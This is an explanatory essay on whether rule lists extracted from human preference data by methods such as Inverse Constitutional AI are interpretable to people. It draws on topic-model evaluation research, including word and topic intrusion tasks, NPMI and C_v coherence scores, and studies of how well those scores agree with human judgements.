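# Testing whether automatically discovered principle sets are interpretable to people

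## What is a discovered principle set, and what does it mean to call it interpretable?

A discovered principle set is a short list of rules in ordinary language that a program has extracted from a large collection of human choices or conversations. Researchers also call such a list a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a way of training language models in which people write down principles and a model judges responses by them. Discovery works in reverse, starting from existing judgements and searching for principles that would reproduce them.

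Suppose a company has 5,000 records of people comparing two chatbot responses and picking the better one. No employee can read 10,000 long responses and work out what people were choosing for. A discovery program turns these records into ten sentences, one of which is "select the more polite output". These numbers are illustrative. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) printed shorter lists of three or five rules, drawn from samples of about ten to a few hundred response pairs. Ten is still a realistic length, because *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that five to ten plain-language concepts account for much of the preference signal in six well-known datasets.

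Developers call these lists interpretable, and much of the case for using them rests on that claim. Someone who can read a summary of thousands of choices can spot a bias in them, remove a rule, or object to the whole list. Whether people can actually do these things with such a list is an empirical question.

### Choices without reasons

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response an annotator preferred. (The annotator is usually a person, sometimes another model.) Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write an entry as `(p, r_A, r_B, y)`, where `p` is the prompt, `r_A` and `r_B` are the responses, and `y` is 1 if the annotator preferred A and 0 if B. They then split the process that produces an entry into three factors:

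`Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)`

Someone writes a prompt, one or more models generate two responses, and an annotator labels them. The responses limit what anyone can discover from the dataset. If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the dataset holds no information about politeness, however much the annotators cared about it.

Developers use these pairs in bulk to train models and to rank them on public leaderboards, and the label is enough for both purposes. As Findeis (2026) explains in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, users of such a leaderboard learn that annotators prefer a model but not why, because style, tone, accuracy and everything else are combined into a single number. The pairs don't record reasons either, and a reason guessed from the two texts may be wrong. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and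 colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The winning reply looks better because it is more detailed, but the annotator complained in a note that the losing reply was dismissive.

### How Inverse Constitutional AI builds a list

The method of Findeis and colleagues has five steps, which they call generation, clustering, subsampling, testing and filtering.

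In the generation step, a language model looks at one preference pair at a time, with the annotator's choice marked, and proposes rules that might explain the choice. By default, the model gets two prompts. The first is for likely rules of any kind. The second describes the annotator as looking for bad responses, which brings out rules about faults. Both prompts require rules of ten words or fewer that begin "Select the response that". The rules are short and grammatical because of these instructions, so their readability is not a finding about the annotators.

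Thousands of pairs yield thousands of candidate rules, many of them nearly identical. In the clustering step, an embedding model converts each rule into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to rules with similar meanings. A standard algorithm (k-means) then sorts the rules into a fixed number of groups. Subsampling keeps one randomly chosen rule from each group, so the exact wording people read depends partly on chance.

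Next, a language model tests the rules. It receives a batch of them and a pair, this time without the annotator's choice. For each rule separately, it answers "A", "B" or, if the rule does not apply, "None". Findeis and colleagues call this answer a vote. Comparing the votes with the recorded choices gives counts of correct, incorrect and not applicable votes for each rule. A rule's coverage is the share of pairs on which its vote is A or B.

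Filtering drops the rules that do not help to recover the choices and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones and keeps the top n. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs. A rule about detail applies to 600 and is right on 360, for a net score of 120. A rule about politeness applies to 150 and is right on 120, for a net score of 90. The rule about detail ranks higher, although its accuracy is 60% and the politeness rule's is 80%. A third rule is right on all 80 pairs it applies to, but it is dropped because it covers only 8% of pairs. The ranking therefore favours broad rules over narrower, more accurate ones, which is a defensible choice for a summary.

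Behind the five steps stands a formal objective:

`maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over all lists c with |c| ≤ n`

Here `p_o` stands for the original preferences, `c` for a candidate list of at most n principles, and `p_M(c)` for the preferences a language model M produces when it judges the same pairs using that list. Agreement, called reconstruction accuracy from here on, is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of preferences match. M is the executor, the part of the system that uses the list to make the final choice. The prompt instructs M to follow the principles where they apply and to choose at random where they do not.

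The five steps only approximate this objective, since they score rules one by one while the objective scores the list as a whole. Two rules that are right about the same pairs can both get in, though an optional extra round of clustering is meant to prevent this. The formula includes M but no human reader. Findeis and colleagues do require the principles to be "human-readable", but only as a condition on what may count as a list. The algorithm measures how well a model can work with the list. They also acknowledge that the executor has room to interpret, because a list can be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

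Other methods produce similar results. Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two responses in each preference pair. This network rewrites a model's internal numbers as a few active features out of many, and a language model then describes each feature in a phrase such as "uses emojis". Bell and colleagues start from the reasons annotators wrote for their choices. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, don't use preference pairs. They had a model identify the values expressed in about 308,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude, then grouped the resulting 3,307 labels, such as "intellectual curiosity", into a hierarchy.

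### An old complaint about the word

Researchers disagreed about what "interpretable" means well before any of these methods existed. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that machine learning papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covered several distinct ideas, which he grouped under transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works. In its strictest form, simulatability, a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Another form, decomposability, requires each part of the model to have an intuitive explanation. Post-hoc explanation covers useful information about a decision that doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, such as the verbal accounts people give of their own behaviour.

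A principle set fits this scheme awkwardly. As an account of the annotators' choices, it is a post-hoc explanation, because it is produced afterward and doesn't show how anyone made them. As a recipe for new choices, it is transparent only in its text, which is ten short sentences with plain meanings. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model applies those sentences to make each choice, and nobody can work through that step by hand. A person could simulate a different procedure, in which a human reader applies the principles, but it is far from obvious that the two procedures would make the same choices.

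Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". They complained that researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as short rule lists, then optimise within that class and rely on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". They distinguish evaluations in which people do the real task, those in which people do a simplified task, and those without people, which use a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. They consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. Reconstruction accuracy with a language model as executor is such a proxy. It may be a good one, but the evidence for that would have to come from people using the lists of principles.

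### Five things the word can mean

Calling a principle set "interpretable" can mean at least five different things. The set is *readable* if its sentences are well worded and a newcomer understands them at once. It is *coherent* if each principle is about one idea, and *shared* if different readers who apply a principle to the same pair reach the same vote. It is *usable* if someone who has it can predict decisions, and *faithful* if it matches the reasons the annotators actually had.

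An invented principle shows how far these can come apart: "Select the response that shows more respect for the user."

It is readable. It has ten common words and no jargon. It is also coherent, at least on its face, since respect is one idea. (Compare a rule that Findeis and colleagues did obtain, which favours the response that "is more concise and structured". A response can be short and shapeless, or long and neatly divided under headings, and then the rule pulls both ways.)

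Two readers can understand every word of the principle and still interpret it differently. For example, a user asks whether a business plan is sound. Response A praises the effort and gently raises two worries, while Response B says the plan will lose money and shows the arithmetic. Applying the principle, one reader votes for A because it is courteous, and the other votes for B because it treats the user as an adult who can take bad news.

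Whether the principle is usable depends on who uses it. Suppose the executor model always takes "respect" to mean courtesy, and recovers 70% of the recorded choices on the pairs where the principle applies. The principle works for that model, but a group of human readers, half of whom have the other notion of respect, may do barely better than chance. Reconstruction accuracy would miss this because it measures only how well the model does.

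Suppose, finally, that the annotators paid no attention to respect. They preferred longer responses, and courteous responses tend to be longer. The principle would then predict their choices without being faithful to their reasons. Findeis and colleagues make no causal claim for their principles, and they point out that several quite different lists may fit the same data equally well. One of their lists, built from ordinary human judgements, opens with a rule to select the response that "includes redundant information", which they doubt any annotator consciously followed.

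The reverse can also happen. "Select the response with more second-person pronouns" is an ugly rule, but readers will agree on which response it selects because they only have to count. An annotator's true reason might be that one response felt right for the person who asked. A principle stating that reason would be faithful but nearly useless for prediction.

People's agreement with a principle may not show that they understand it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Wording may matter as well. "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" could draw different levels of support, although the paper treats them as logically equivalent. That equivalence is debatable, since an AI that keeps quiet about an awkward fact has perhaps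 deceived nobody but has still not been quite honest. Sensitivity to wording would be a problem for a method that picks its wording at random from a group of similar rules, because people could approve or reject the same group depending on which rule was picked.

### Agreement beyond guessing

One can test whether readers share a principle by counting how often their votes match. The raw count overstates how much they share it, because two readers who each choose between two responses by coin toss will still match half the time.

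Chance-corrected agreement removes what guessing would produce. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from guessing, and divides by the largest improvement on guessing that was possible. If two readers match on 80% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%, the result is

(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than guessing, and a negative score means worse than guessing. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of this type, is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement. Here that is 1 - 0.2/0.5, which is 0.6 again. Alpha also works with more than two readers and with missing votes.

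Findeis reports that human annotators agree with one another 65.7% of the time on AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 preference pairs, each judged by four people. If guessing gives 50% agreement, that is about 0.31 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is full agreement. The annotators gave overall preferences rather than votes on a principle, but a principle set has to explain choices of this kind.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a principle seldom applies. Suppose two readers each answer "not applicable" on 90% of pairs and split their remaining votes evenly between the two responses. If they voted without reading the responses, they would still match on 81.5% of pairs, almost entirely because both answered "not applicable". An observed agreement of 85% therefore gives a corrected score of only (0.85 - 0.815)/(1 - 0.815), or about 0.19. Many discovered principles are narrow,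 and raw agreement percentages provide very little information about them.

### Why topic models are a fair comparison

Topic modelling researchers have been testing machine-made categories on people since 2009. A topic model is a statistical model that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents and groups them into topics. In the usual version, each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, each document is a mixture of topics, and a reader sees only the most probable words of each topic. A topic from a newspaper archive might appear as "court, judge, trial, jury, appeal" (an invented example). The model doesn't label the topic, so a person has to decide whether the words are about legal proceedings or about nothing in particular.

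Principle sets pose much the same problem. In both cases, software groups more text than anyone will read, and people then have to make sense of the groups without an answer key. Researchers can check the votes against the recorded preferences, but not the principles, because different lists of principles can fit the same choices. They have a true list to compare against only when they build the data from rules they chose, as Findeis and colleagues did in small artificial datasets with rules such as "prefer cats over dogs".

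*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Kostolansky, 2024), a master's thesis independently given the same name, first grouped the preference pairs and then had a language model write a principle for each group. The groups unintentionally followed the topics of the conversations rather than the preferences, but the language model still wrote readable principles for them.

The comparison with topics is weaker on that last point. A muddled topic usually looks muddled because readers see only its words, but a principle is a finished sentence, and a language model can write a smooth sentence about a group whose members don't belong together. Someone who sees only the sentence is unlikely to notice, so a useful test has to make people work with the group itself. Doshi-Velez and Kim interpret the standard test for topics as a prediction task, in which a person who has understood what the model grouped together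 should be able to pick out the item that does not belong.

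## How does the intruder test measure whether a topic makes sense to people?

Researchers had no list of correct topics to check against, so they long judged a topic model by fitting it to part of a collection and calculating how probable it made the words in the remaining documents. This measure, called held-out likelihood, involves no human judgment of the topics. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) observed that most papers nevertheless printed a few sample topics or asserted that the topics were meaningful. They devised two tasks to test whether this was true. In both, a person looks for the item that does not belong.

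### Finding the odd word out

In the word intrusion task, a worker sees six words in random order and tries to pick the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth is an intruder. Chang and colleagues give the example of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. Most people pick "apple" at once because the other words are all animals. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, no word stands out, so people guess. Workers don't have to say what they think "coherent" means, because their answers can be scored as right or wrong.

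The difficulty of the task depends on the intruder. Chang and colleagues drew it at random from words with a low probability in the topic being tested and a high probability in some other topic. The low probability makes the intruder less likely to fit the topic, as "goat" would fit a topic about animals. The high probability in another topic keeps workers from picking out the intruder just because it is rare. The researchers also removed proper nouns from the texts, because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge, and told workers to attend to meaning and ignore grammar and spelling.

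The score for a topic is its model precision, the fraction of workers who find the intruder:

`MP = (1/S) × Σ_s 1(i_s = ω)`

Here `S` is the number of workers, `i_s` is the word that worker s picked, `ω` is the true intruder, and `1(...)` equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. If six of eight workers find the intruder, precision is 0.75. A worker who guesses among six words is right one time in six, and the correction for chance from the previous section gives

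(0.75 - 1/6)/(1 - 1/6) = 0.70

Chang and colleagues report the uncorrected precision. With eight workers, one changed answer moves a topic's precision by 0.125, so it is a rough estimate.

A topic can score low because most workers choose the same word other than the intruder, or because their answers scatter. One topic from the *New York Times* had the top words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had placed it in the topic. Precision was therefore at most 0.125, which is worse than guessing. These workers agreed that the model had one word wrong, and deleting it would leave a clear topic about lawmaking. On a list like the one with the platypus, the answers would scatter. Model precision counts both topics as failures, so distinguishing them requires looking at the individual answers.

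### Matching topics to a document

A topic model also estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. The topic intrusion task checks these estimates. A worker reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of that document, and the fourth is chosen at random from the topics with low shares. The worker picks the topic that does not belong.

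People who read only the opening are at a disadvantage because the model has processed the whole text. Chang and colleagues defend this shortcut by arguing that newspaper and encyclopedia articles begin with an overview, and that people searching a collection usually see a title and a snippet.

The score gives more weight to some mistakes than to others. Rejecting a topic that supposedly makes up half the document is a bigger disagreement with the model than rejecting one that makes up a twentieth. Topic log odds captures this:

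`TLO = (1/S) × Σ_s [log θ(true intruder) - log θ(topic picked by worker s)]`

The symbol `θ` stands for the model's estimate of a topic's share of the document. Choosing the intruder adds zero to the score and any other choice adds a negative number, so the best possible score is zero.

Suppose the intruder has a share of 1%. Five of eight workers find it, two pick a topic with a share of 10%, and one picks a topic with a share of 50%. With natural logarithms, the score is

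(2 × log(0.01/0.10) + log(0.01/0.50))/8 = -1.06

If the same eight people gave the same answers but the model had set the intruder's share at 0.01%, the score would drop to -2.79. A comparison of two models by topic log odds therefore partly reflects how close to zero each model sets its smallest shares.

The measure gives sensible scores for individual documents. Wikipedia's article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored high because it was easy for both people and the model to classify. The article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored low because the model's division of it into topics did not match what readers saw in it.

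### Better predictors, worse topics

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models with different assumptions about how topics mix within a document. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits each document's mixture separately, without assumptions about it. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats the mixtures as draws from one common distribution, in which topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows topics to be correlated, so a document about genetics can be more likely to also be about medicine.

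The researchers fitted each kind of model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and, separately, to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. This produced 18 models with 1,800 topics in total. They held out a fifth of the documents to measure how well the models predicted unseen text. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, did each intruder task, for 7 to 15 cents per batch of ten.

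Across models, precision tended to fall as held-out likelihood rose. CTM generally predicted held-out text best but did worst in the tests with people. LDA did best on word intrusion in most cases. The precision of pLSI fell as the number of topics grew, which Chang and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Average precision for the 18 models was roughly between 0.65 and 0.80, or 0.58 and 0.76 after correction for guessing, so even the weaker models produced many topics that people could make sense of.

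Topic intrusion gave a similar ranking, with LDA and pLSI generally ahead of CTM. Average topic log odds ranged from about -1.0 to about -2.5. At -1.0, the topic a worker picked typically had 2.7 times the share of the true intruder, and at -2.5 about twelve times. The score hardly changed with the number of topics for LDA and pLSI, but it fell for CTM as prediction improved. Some of CTM's deficit may come from the formula, because Chang and colleagues smoothed the shares in LDA and pLSI so that none could become tiny, and CTM has no equivalent floor.

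Chang and colleagues measured prediction by likelihood and by rank, meaning how high the actual words came in the model's list of expected words. CTM predicted best in five of the six comparisons by rank but in only three of the six by likelihood. We can safely conclude that better prediction did not bring better topics, but three model types and two collections are limited evidence for a general rule that better prediction makes topics less interpretable.

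Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models with more topics make finer distinctions, which help prediction but are less useful to people. The other is that CTM identifies topics that occur together, so the intruder for one topic may come from a closely related one and be hard to spot.

This explanation for CTM suggests that its topics may have been no less coherent than LDA's and merely faced harder intruders. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, examined this effect in six newer and older topic models of philosophy of science articles. The closer an intruder was in meaning to the topic's words, the less often their annotators found it. The correlation was weak, at -0.145, and correcting for it did not change the ranking of the models. However, the six models did not include CTM, for which related intruders should be most common.

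The result matters for principle sets because reconstruction accuracy, like held-out likelihood, measures prediction without a human reader. The parallel is imperfect because the executor processes the wording of the principles, whereas held-out likelihood would be the same if every word in the vocabulary were replaced by a number.

### Asking people for a rating

A simpler approach is to show people a topic and ask how good it is. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) had nine people rate 237 topics from news articles and books on a three-point scale, from 1 for "useless" to 3 for "useful". They showed each topic as its ten most probable words, with no intruder. They asked raters to consider whether the topic was coherent, meaningful and interpretable, whether it resembled a subject heading, and whether they could easily label it. A useful topic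 was one the raters could imagine using to search for documents on a subject.

All nine raters gave the top score to a topic that began "space earth moon science scientist" and the bottom score to one that began "dog moment hand face love". Newman and colleagues describe the useless topics as stable statistical features of the collections, so the words did occur together in the texts, even though people had no use for them as a group. Raters largely agreed on the ordering, with an average correlation between one rater and the rest of 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the collection and the method of averaging.

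Ratings measure whether a group of words would be worth having as a category, which the intruder test does not. In *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) collected ratings for the topics that Chang and colleagues had used, after removing the intruders. One Wikipedia topic had a perfect intrusion score but a rating of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its six words, including the intruder, were "choice", "count", "give", "i.e.", "simply" and "unionist". Everyone found the intruder because it was so remote from the other words, although those words had no evident theme. People also missed the intruder in some topics that raters thought sensible.

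When Lau and colleagues averaged over all the topics of a model, ratings and intrusion scores correlated at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.92 for news, so either task works for choosing between two large models. For individual topics, the correlation was only about 0.65. Part of that gap is noise, since intrusion scores from two random halves of the workers, around ten people in each, correlated at only about 0.75. A principle set is more like a handful of individual topics, and its readers want to know whether each principle makes sense, so the choice of task matters.

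Ratings also have a weakness, because they combine several qualities into one number. A rater who gives a topic a 2 may have found it clear but too broad to search with, or useful apart from two baffling words. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, object that a rating does not record how the person interpreted the topic. An intrusion answer doesn't record this either, but it can be checked against a correct answer.

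### What a found intruder leaves open

Word intrusion is an incomplete test of coherence because it measures how different a topic's words are from an outsider, and they can all differ from the outsider without being closely related to one another. Morstatter and Liu (2016), in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, addressed this by asking workers to choose two intruders when the list contained only one. Nearly everyone should use one choice on the real intruder. If the remaining five words belong together equally well, the other choices will be spread among them. If one of the five fits poorly, most of the other choices will go to it. They measured this spread by its entropy, which is high when the choices are spread evenly and low when they are concentrated on one word.

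Every worker found the intruder in two of the Wikipedia topics, but the topics had different scatter scores. "Film, series, show, television, films" scored 1.00, while "canada, canadian, north, ontario, http" scored 0.20, presumably because of "http". Across 185 topics, the correlation between scatter score and model precision was only 0.09.

That figure probably exaggerates how little the two have in common. Morstatter and Liu describe their intruders only as low-probability words, and some were as strange as "bubblegrunge" and "anagarika". A worker can reject such words for rarity alone, which Chang and colleagues had tried to prevent. Easy intruders push precision towards its maximum whatever the topic is like. The new measure isn't enough on its own either, because a list with no theme would also scatter people's choices and so score highly.

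Word intrusion also doesn't show whether two topics differ from each other. A model could produce the same topic twice and score perfectly on both copies. Principle sets can contain duplicates too. To test whether topics differ, Prouteau and colleagues added a task in which annotators see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. The model that scored lowest on intrusion (0.69) scored highest on this task (0.80). The task was hard, partly because the researchers mixed only the most similar topics. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.27, compared with 0.69 for intrusion.

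Most of this work concerns lists of words. In *Topic Intrusion for Automatic Topic Model Evaluation*, Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2018) argue that the coherence of these lists offers little insight into how useful topics are for describing documents. They returned to the topic intrusion task of Chang and colleagues and developed a program that guesses the outlier topic for a document. The program did substantially better than earlier methods, and they propose it as an alternative way to evaluate topic models.

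Other researchers have used an intruder document instead of an intruder word. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports such a test on topics found by TopicGPT, a tool that uses a language model to propose topics and assign texts to them. Annotators saw five summaries of conversations from one topic and a sixth from another. In three versions of the task, they found the intruder between 93% and 98% of the time, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.83 to 0.94. This test is closer to what a principle set needs, because people judge the members of the group. But the task requires only the summaries, so the score would stay the same even if the name the software gave the group were wrong or far too broad.

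People can also agree on an intruder while having different ideas of what the topic is, so a high intrusion score does not establish that they understand the topic in the same way. Hingmire and colleagues asked 36 people to label topics and explain their labels. One topic, from a programming forum, began with the words "lock thread locking transaction block". One participant, remembering a university course, labelled it "Operating Systems". Another labelled it as concurrency control and database management. Both would spot "furniture" as an intruder among those words, yet they might classify a post about database transactions differently.

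Hingmire and colleagues consider a topic interpretable to a person who can build a situation around its words. They expect people with different backgrounds to build different situations, so they don't regard varied labels as a defect. This position is reasonable for a scholar exploring an archive, but harder to accept for principles, because readers have to use a principle to decide how to vote.

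The test provides equally little evidence that a topic is usable. Picking the topic that fits a document least well out of four is much easier than deciding which of a hundred topics a new document belongs to, and word intrusion doesn't involve documents.

Topics have no annotators' reasons to match, so the closest equivalent to faithfulness is whether a topic reflects what the documents are about. Hingmire and colleagues discuss a topic from a collection of poems about works of art, with the top words night, light, moon, stars and day. A reader would naturally label it "celestial phenomena", but poets often use such words figuratively, so the label could misdescribe the poems. Workers would easily spot an intruder among those five words without seeing any of the poems.

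## Do automated coherence scores agree with human readers?

Chang and colleagues had given developers a reason to distrust held-out likelihood, but their intruder tests were too slow to replace it because developers fit many versions of a model before choosing one. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) tried 164 combinations of settings for each type of model they compared. Fitting the fastest model to a collection of Wikipedia articles took about two minutes, but at 50 topics per version, people would have had to judge 8,200 topics to find the best version of one type of model.

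Researchers therefore looked for a formula that would predict people's answers. Most of the formulas assume that words which belong together for a reader also tend to occur near each other in text. A coherence score measures how often a topic's words occur near each other, usually in a large reference collection such as Wikipedia.

### From word counts to a score

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

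`PMI(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]`

A program estimates these probabilities by sliding a window, typically ten words wide, through the reference collection. `P(a)` is the share of windows that contain word a, and `P(a, b)` is the share that contain both words. Suppose "court" appears in 1% of windows and "judge" in 2%. If the words occurred independently, they would appear together in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of the windows. If they actually appear together in 0.002, that is ten times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is ln(10), or about 2.30.

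PMI is biased towards rare words. Take two words that never appear apart. If each is in 1% of windows, their PMI is 4.6, and if each is in 0.01%, it is 9.2, although the bond is equally tight. Normalised PMI (NPMI) corrects for this by dividing by the highest value that a pair with the same joint probability could reach:

`NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / -ln P(a, b)`

For "court" and "judge", this is ln(10)/-ln(0.002) = 2.30/6.21, or about 0.37. The scale runs from -1 for words that never appear together, through 0 for words that appear together as often as expected by chance, to 1 for words that only appear together. A topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words, or 45 pairs for ten words.

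Lau and colleagues give an example of what the correction does. Their raters gave the highest rating to both "cell hormone insulin muscle receptor" and "album band music release song". Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the PMI scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The music words scored lower because they are far more common. The NPMI scores were 0.59 and 0.56.

UMass is one of two other scores that appear often in the literature. It measures how likely a topic word is to appear in a document that contains a higher-ranked word from the same topic. The score is calculated by counting documents, normally those used to fit the model, and is fast because it ignores where the words appear in each document.

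C_v is more indirect. For each word in a topic, it lists the word's NPMI with every word in the topic, then measures how closely that list matches the combined list for the whole topic. Two words can therefore score well even if they never appear together, as long as they tend to appear with the same other words. *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures* (Röder, Both and Hinneburg, 2015), which introduced C_v, gives the example of two competing car brands. Few documents mention both, but each brand often appears near "road" and "speed".

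### The early evidence for the scores

Lau and colleagues tested NPMI on the topics from Chang and colleagues' experiment. When they averaged over all of a model's topics, NPMI correlated with human ratings at 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the topics and the reference collection, and with intruder scores at 0.76 to 0.93. For individual topics, the correlations were lower, at 0.64 to 0.74 for ratings and 0.56 to 0.63 for the intruder test. But a single rater's scores correlated with the average of the other raters' at only about 0.63, so NPMI predicted the group's ratings about as well as one more person would have.

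This was a strong case for using NPMI on the models of the time, but each of the very high correlations came from just nine models, all versions of three statistical methods (LDA, pLSI and CTM).

Röder and colleagues broke the existing coherence scores into interchangeable parts, such as the window size and the way of comparing words, and recombined the parts into 237,912 scores. They compared these scores with human ratings in six datasets. C_v had the highest average correlation, at 0.731, ahead of NPMI at 0.653 and UMass at 0.358.

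Röder and colleagues tried 237,912 formulas on the same ratings, so the best one would fit well partly by luck. To check for this, they left out each dataset in turn and repeated the search on the other five. C_v or a close variant fit best every time, so its success did not depend on any one dataset. They did not report how well the best formula from each search fit the dataset left out, which would have been a harder test.

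### What happened when the models changed

By 2021, many developers had moved to neural topic models, which use neural networks to fit topics. Hoyle and colleagues surveyed forty papers that each introduced such a model and claimed it produced better topics than an earlier method. None included a systematic human evaluation. The most common score was NPMI, used in 26 papers, but only ten papers clearly identified their reference collection. Several computed NPMI over whole documents instead of short windows, a variant that nobody had compared with human judgments.

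Hoyle and colleagues had a theoretical reason to doubt that the old correlations would carry over. Some common ways of learning word embeddings amount to compressing a table of PMI values. A topic model that starts from embeddings uses much the same information as the score, and could produce topics with high NPMI without describing the collection well. Some neural models also had NPMI values well above any in the study by Lau and colleagues, so developers were extrapolating when they assumed that higher scores still meant better topics.

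To test this, the researchers compared a standard version of LDA with two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE (D-VAE) and the Embedded Topic Model (ETM). They fitted each model with 50 topics to Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, choosing the settings that gave the highest NPMI, as developers would. Paid online workers then did the intruder test and rated topics on a three-point scale.

The researchers first ran a simulation to work out how many workers they needed. They compared two models with 50 topics each, where one model had four more topics that were coherent. Simulated workers found the intruder 85% of the time in a coherent topic and one time in six, the rate for guessing, in an incoherent one. The expected gap between the models' average scores was therefore 4/50 × (0.85 - 1/6), or about 0.055. The researchers wanted a 90% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level.

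Their main text gives a minimum of 15 workers per topic for both tasks, but their appendix gives 15 for ratings and 25 for the intruder test. Chang and colleagues used eight. With so few workers, an experiment can easily miss a real difference of this size between two models.

NPMI clearly ranked the models, with D-VAE first and LDA second. On Wikipedia, using the top five words of each topic, D-VAE averaged 0.256 and LDA 0.156. The human results were much closer together, with average intruder scores all between 0.7 and 0.8 and average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3. D-VAE did better on the intruder test and LDA on the ratings, so the human results showed no overall winner.

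For individual topics, NPMI and C_v mostly correlated with workers' answers at about 0.3 to 0.5, and UMass did worse. One worker's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.75, so the workers agreed with one another much more closely than the scores agreed with them.

The correlations are lower than those Lau and colleagues found for individual topics, although the two groups used different correlation formulas. Some of the drop may have come from how Hoyle and colleagues selected models. They kept only the version of each model with the highest NPMI, and most of the resulting topics were good. Topics that are all fairly good are harder to rank with any score. But developers face the same difficulty, because they mostly use the scores to compare two well-tuned models.

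### How often a score picks a false winner

A developer can't tell from a correlation of 0.4 how often a score will give the wrong answer. Hoyle and colleagues estimated this by resampling, which means drawing many random samples from existing data.

The researchers drew two random sets of 50 topics from the 150 that the three models had produced from one collection, and treated each set as the output of a separate model. Each topic kept its automated score. They calculated its human score from a new random sample of workers' answers, allowing repeats, to reflect how much people vary. They then tested whether one set had a significantly higher automated score, and whether people's answers also showed a meaningful advantage for that set. For the intruder test, they treated a gap of less than about 0.05 as no difference. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

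The false discovery rate is the share of significant differences in the automated score that people's answers did not support. For example, if NPMI differed significantly in 300 of the 1,000 draws, and people showed no matching preference in 120 of those 300, the rate would be 120/300, or 40%.

Each score sometimes showed a difference between two sets when people's answers did not. In the main analysis, the lowest rate of this error was 19%, for C_v compared with ratings. For NPMI, the most widely used score, the rate was between 31% and 48%. NPMI also missed real differences, since people's answers still separated the two sets in 47% to 78% of cases where their NPMI was equivalent.

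These rates depend on the set-up. Two random draws from the same pool are likely to be more alike than the outputs of a very good model and a very bad one, and when real differences are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the findings. A developer comparing two very unequal models would probably see fewer errors.

### Obscure words and missing context

Hoyle and colleagues listed the topics on which NPMI and people disagreed most. Six are below, with the first few words of each.

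| Top words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Workers who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| waterline, conning, turrets, boilers, amidships | 0.33 | 1.93 | 65% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| condolences, mourns, mourn, board_of_directors, heartfelt | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
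| city, mayor, state, new_york | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The first two topics consist of abbreviations from company earnings reports and words for parts of ships. Both groups are sensible, and their words often occur together, but few workers would know what "otc" or "conning" means. In general, workers were less likely to say they knew a topic's words when its NPMI was higher (correlation -0.29). They said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE, the model with the highest NPMI.

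The last two topics show the opposite error. "Medicaid" and "uninsured" are clearly related, and nearly everyone found the intruder. Yet both topics have low NPMI, perhaps because writers seldom use such words within ten words of each other.

The intruder test arguably misjudged the topics about bedrooms and condolences, which the automated score rated as coherent. They correspond to real estate listings and obituaries, both common in the *New York Times*, and would be useful to someone working with the newspaper's archive. Yet only 23% of workers found the intruder in each, barely more than the 17% expected from guessing. "Taxes" looks out of place beside "bedroom" to someone who isn't thinking of a property listing.

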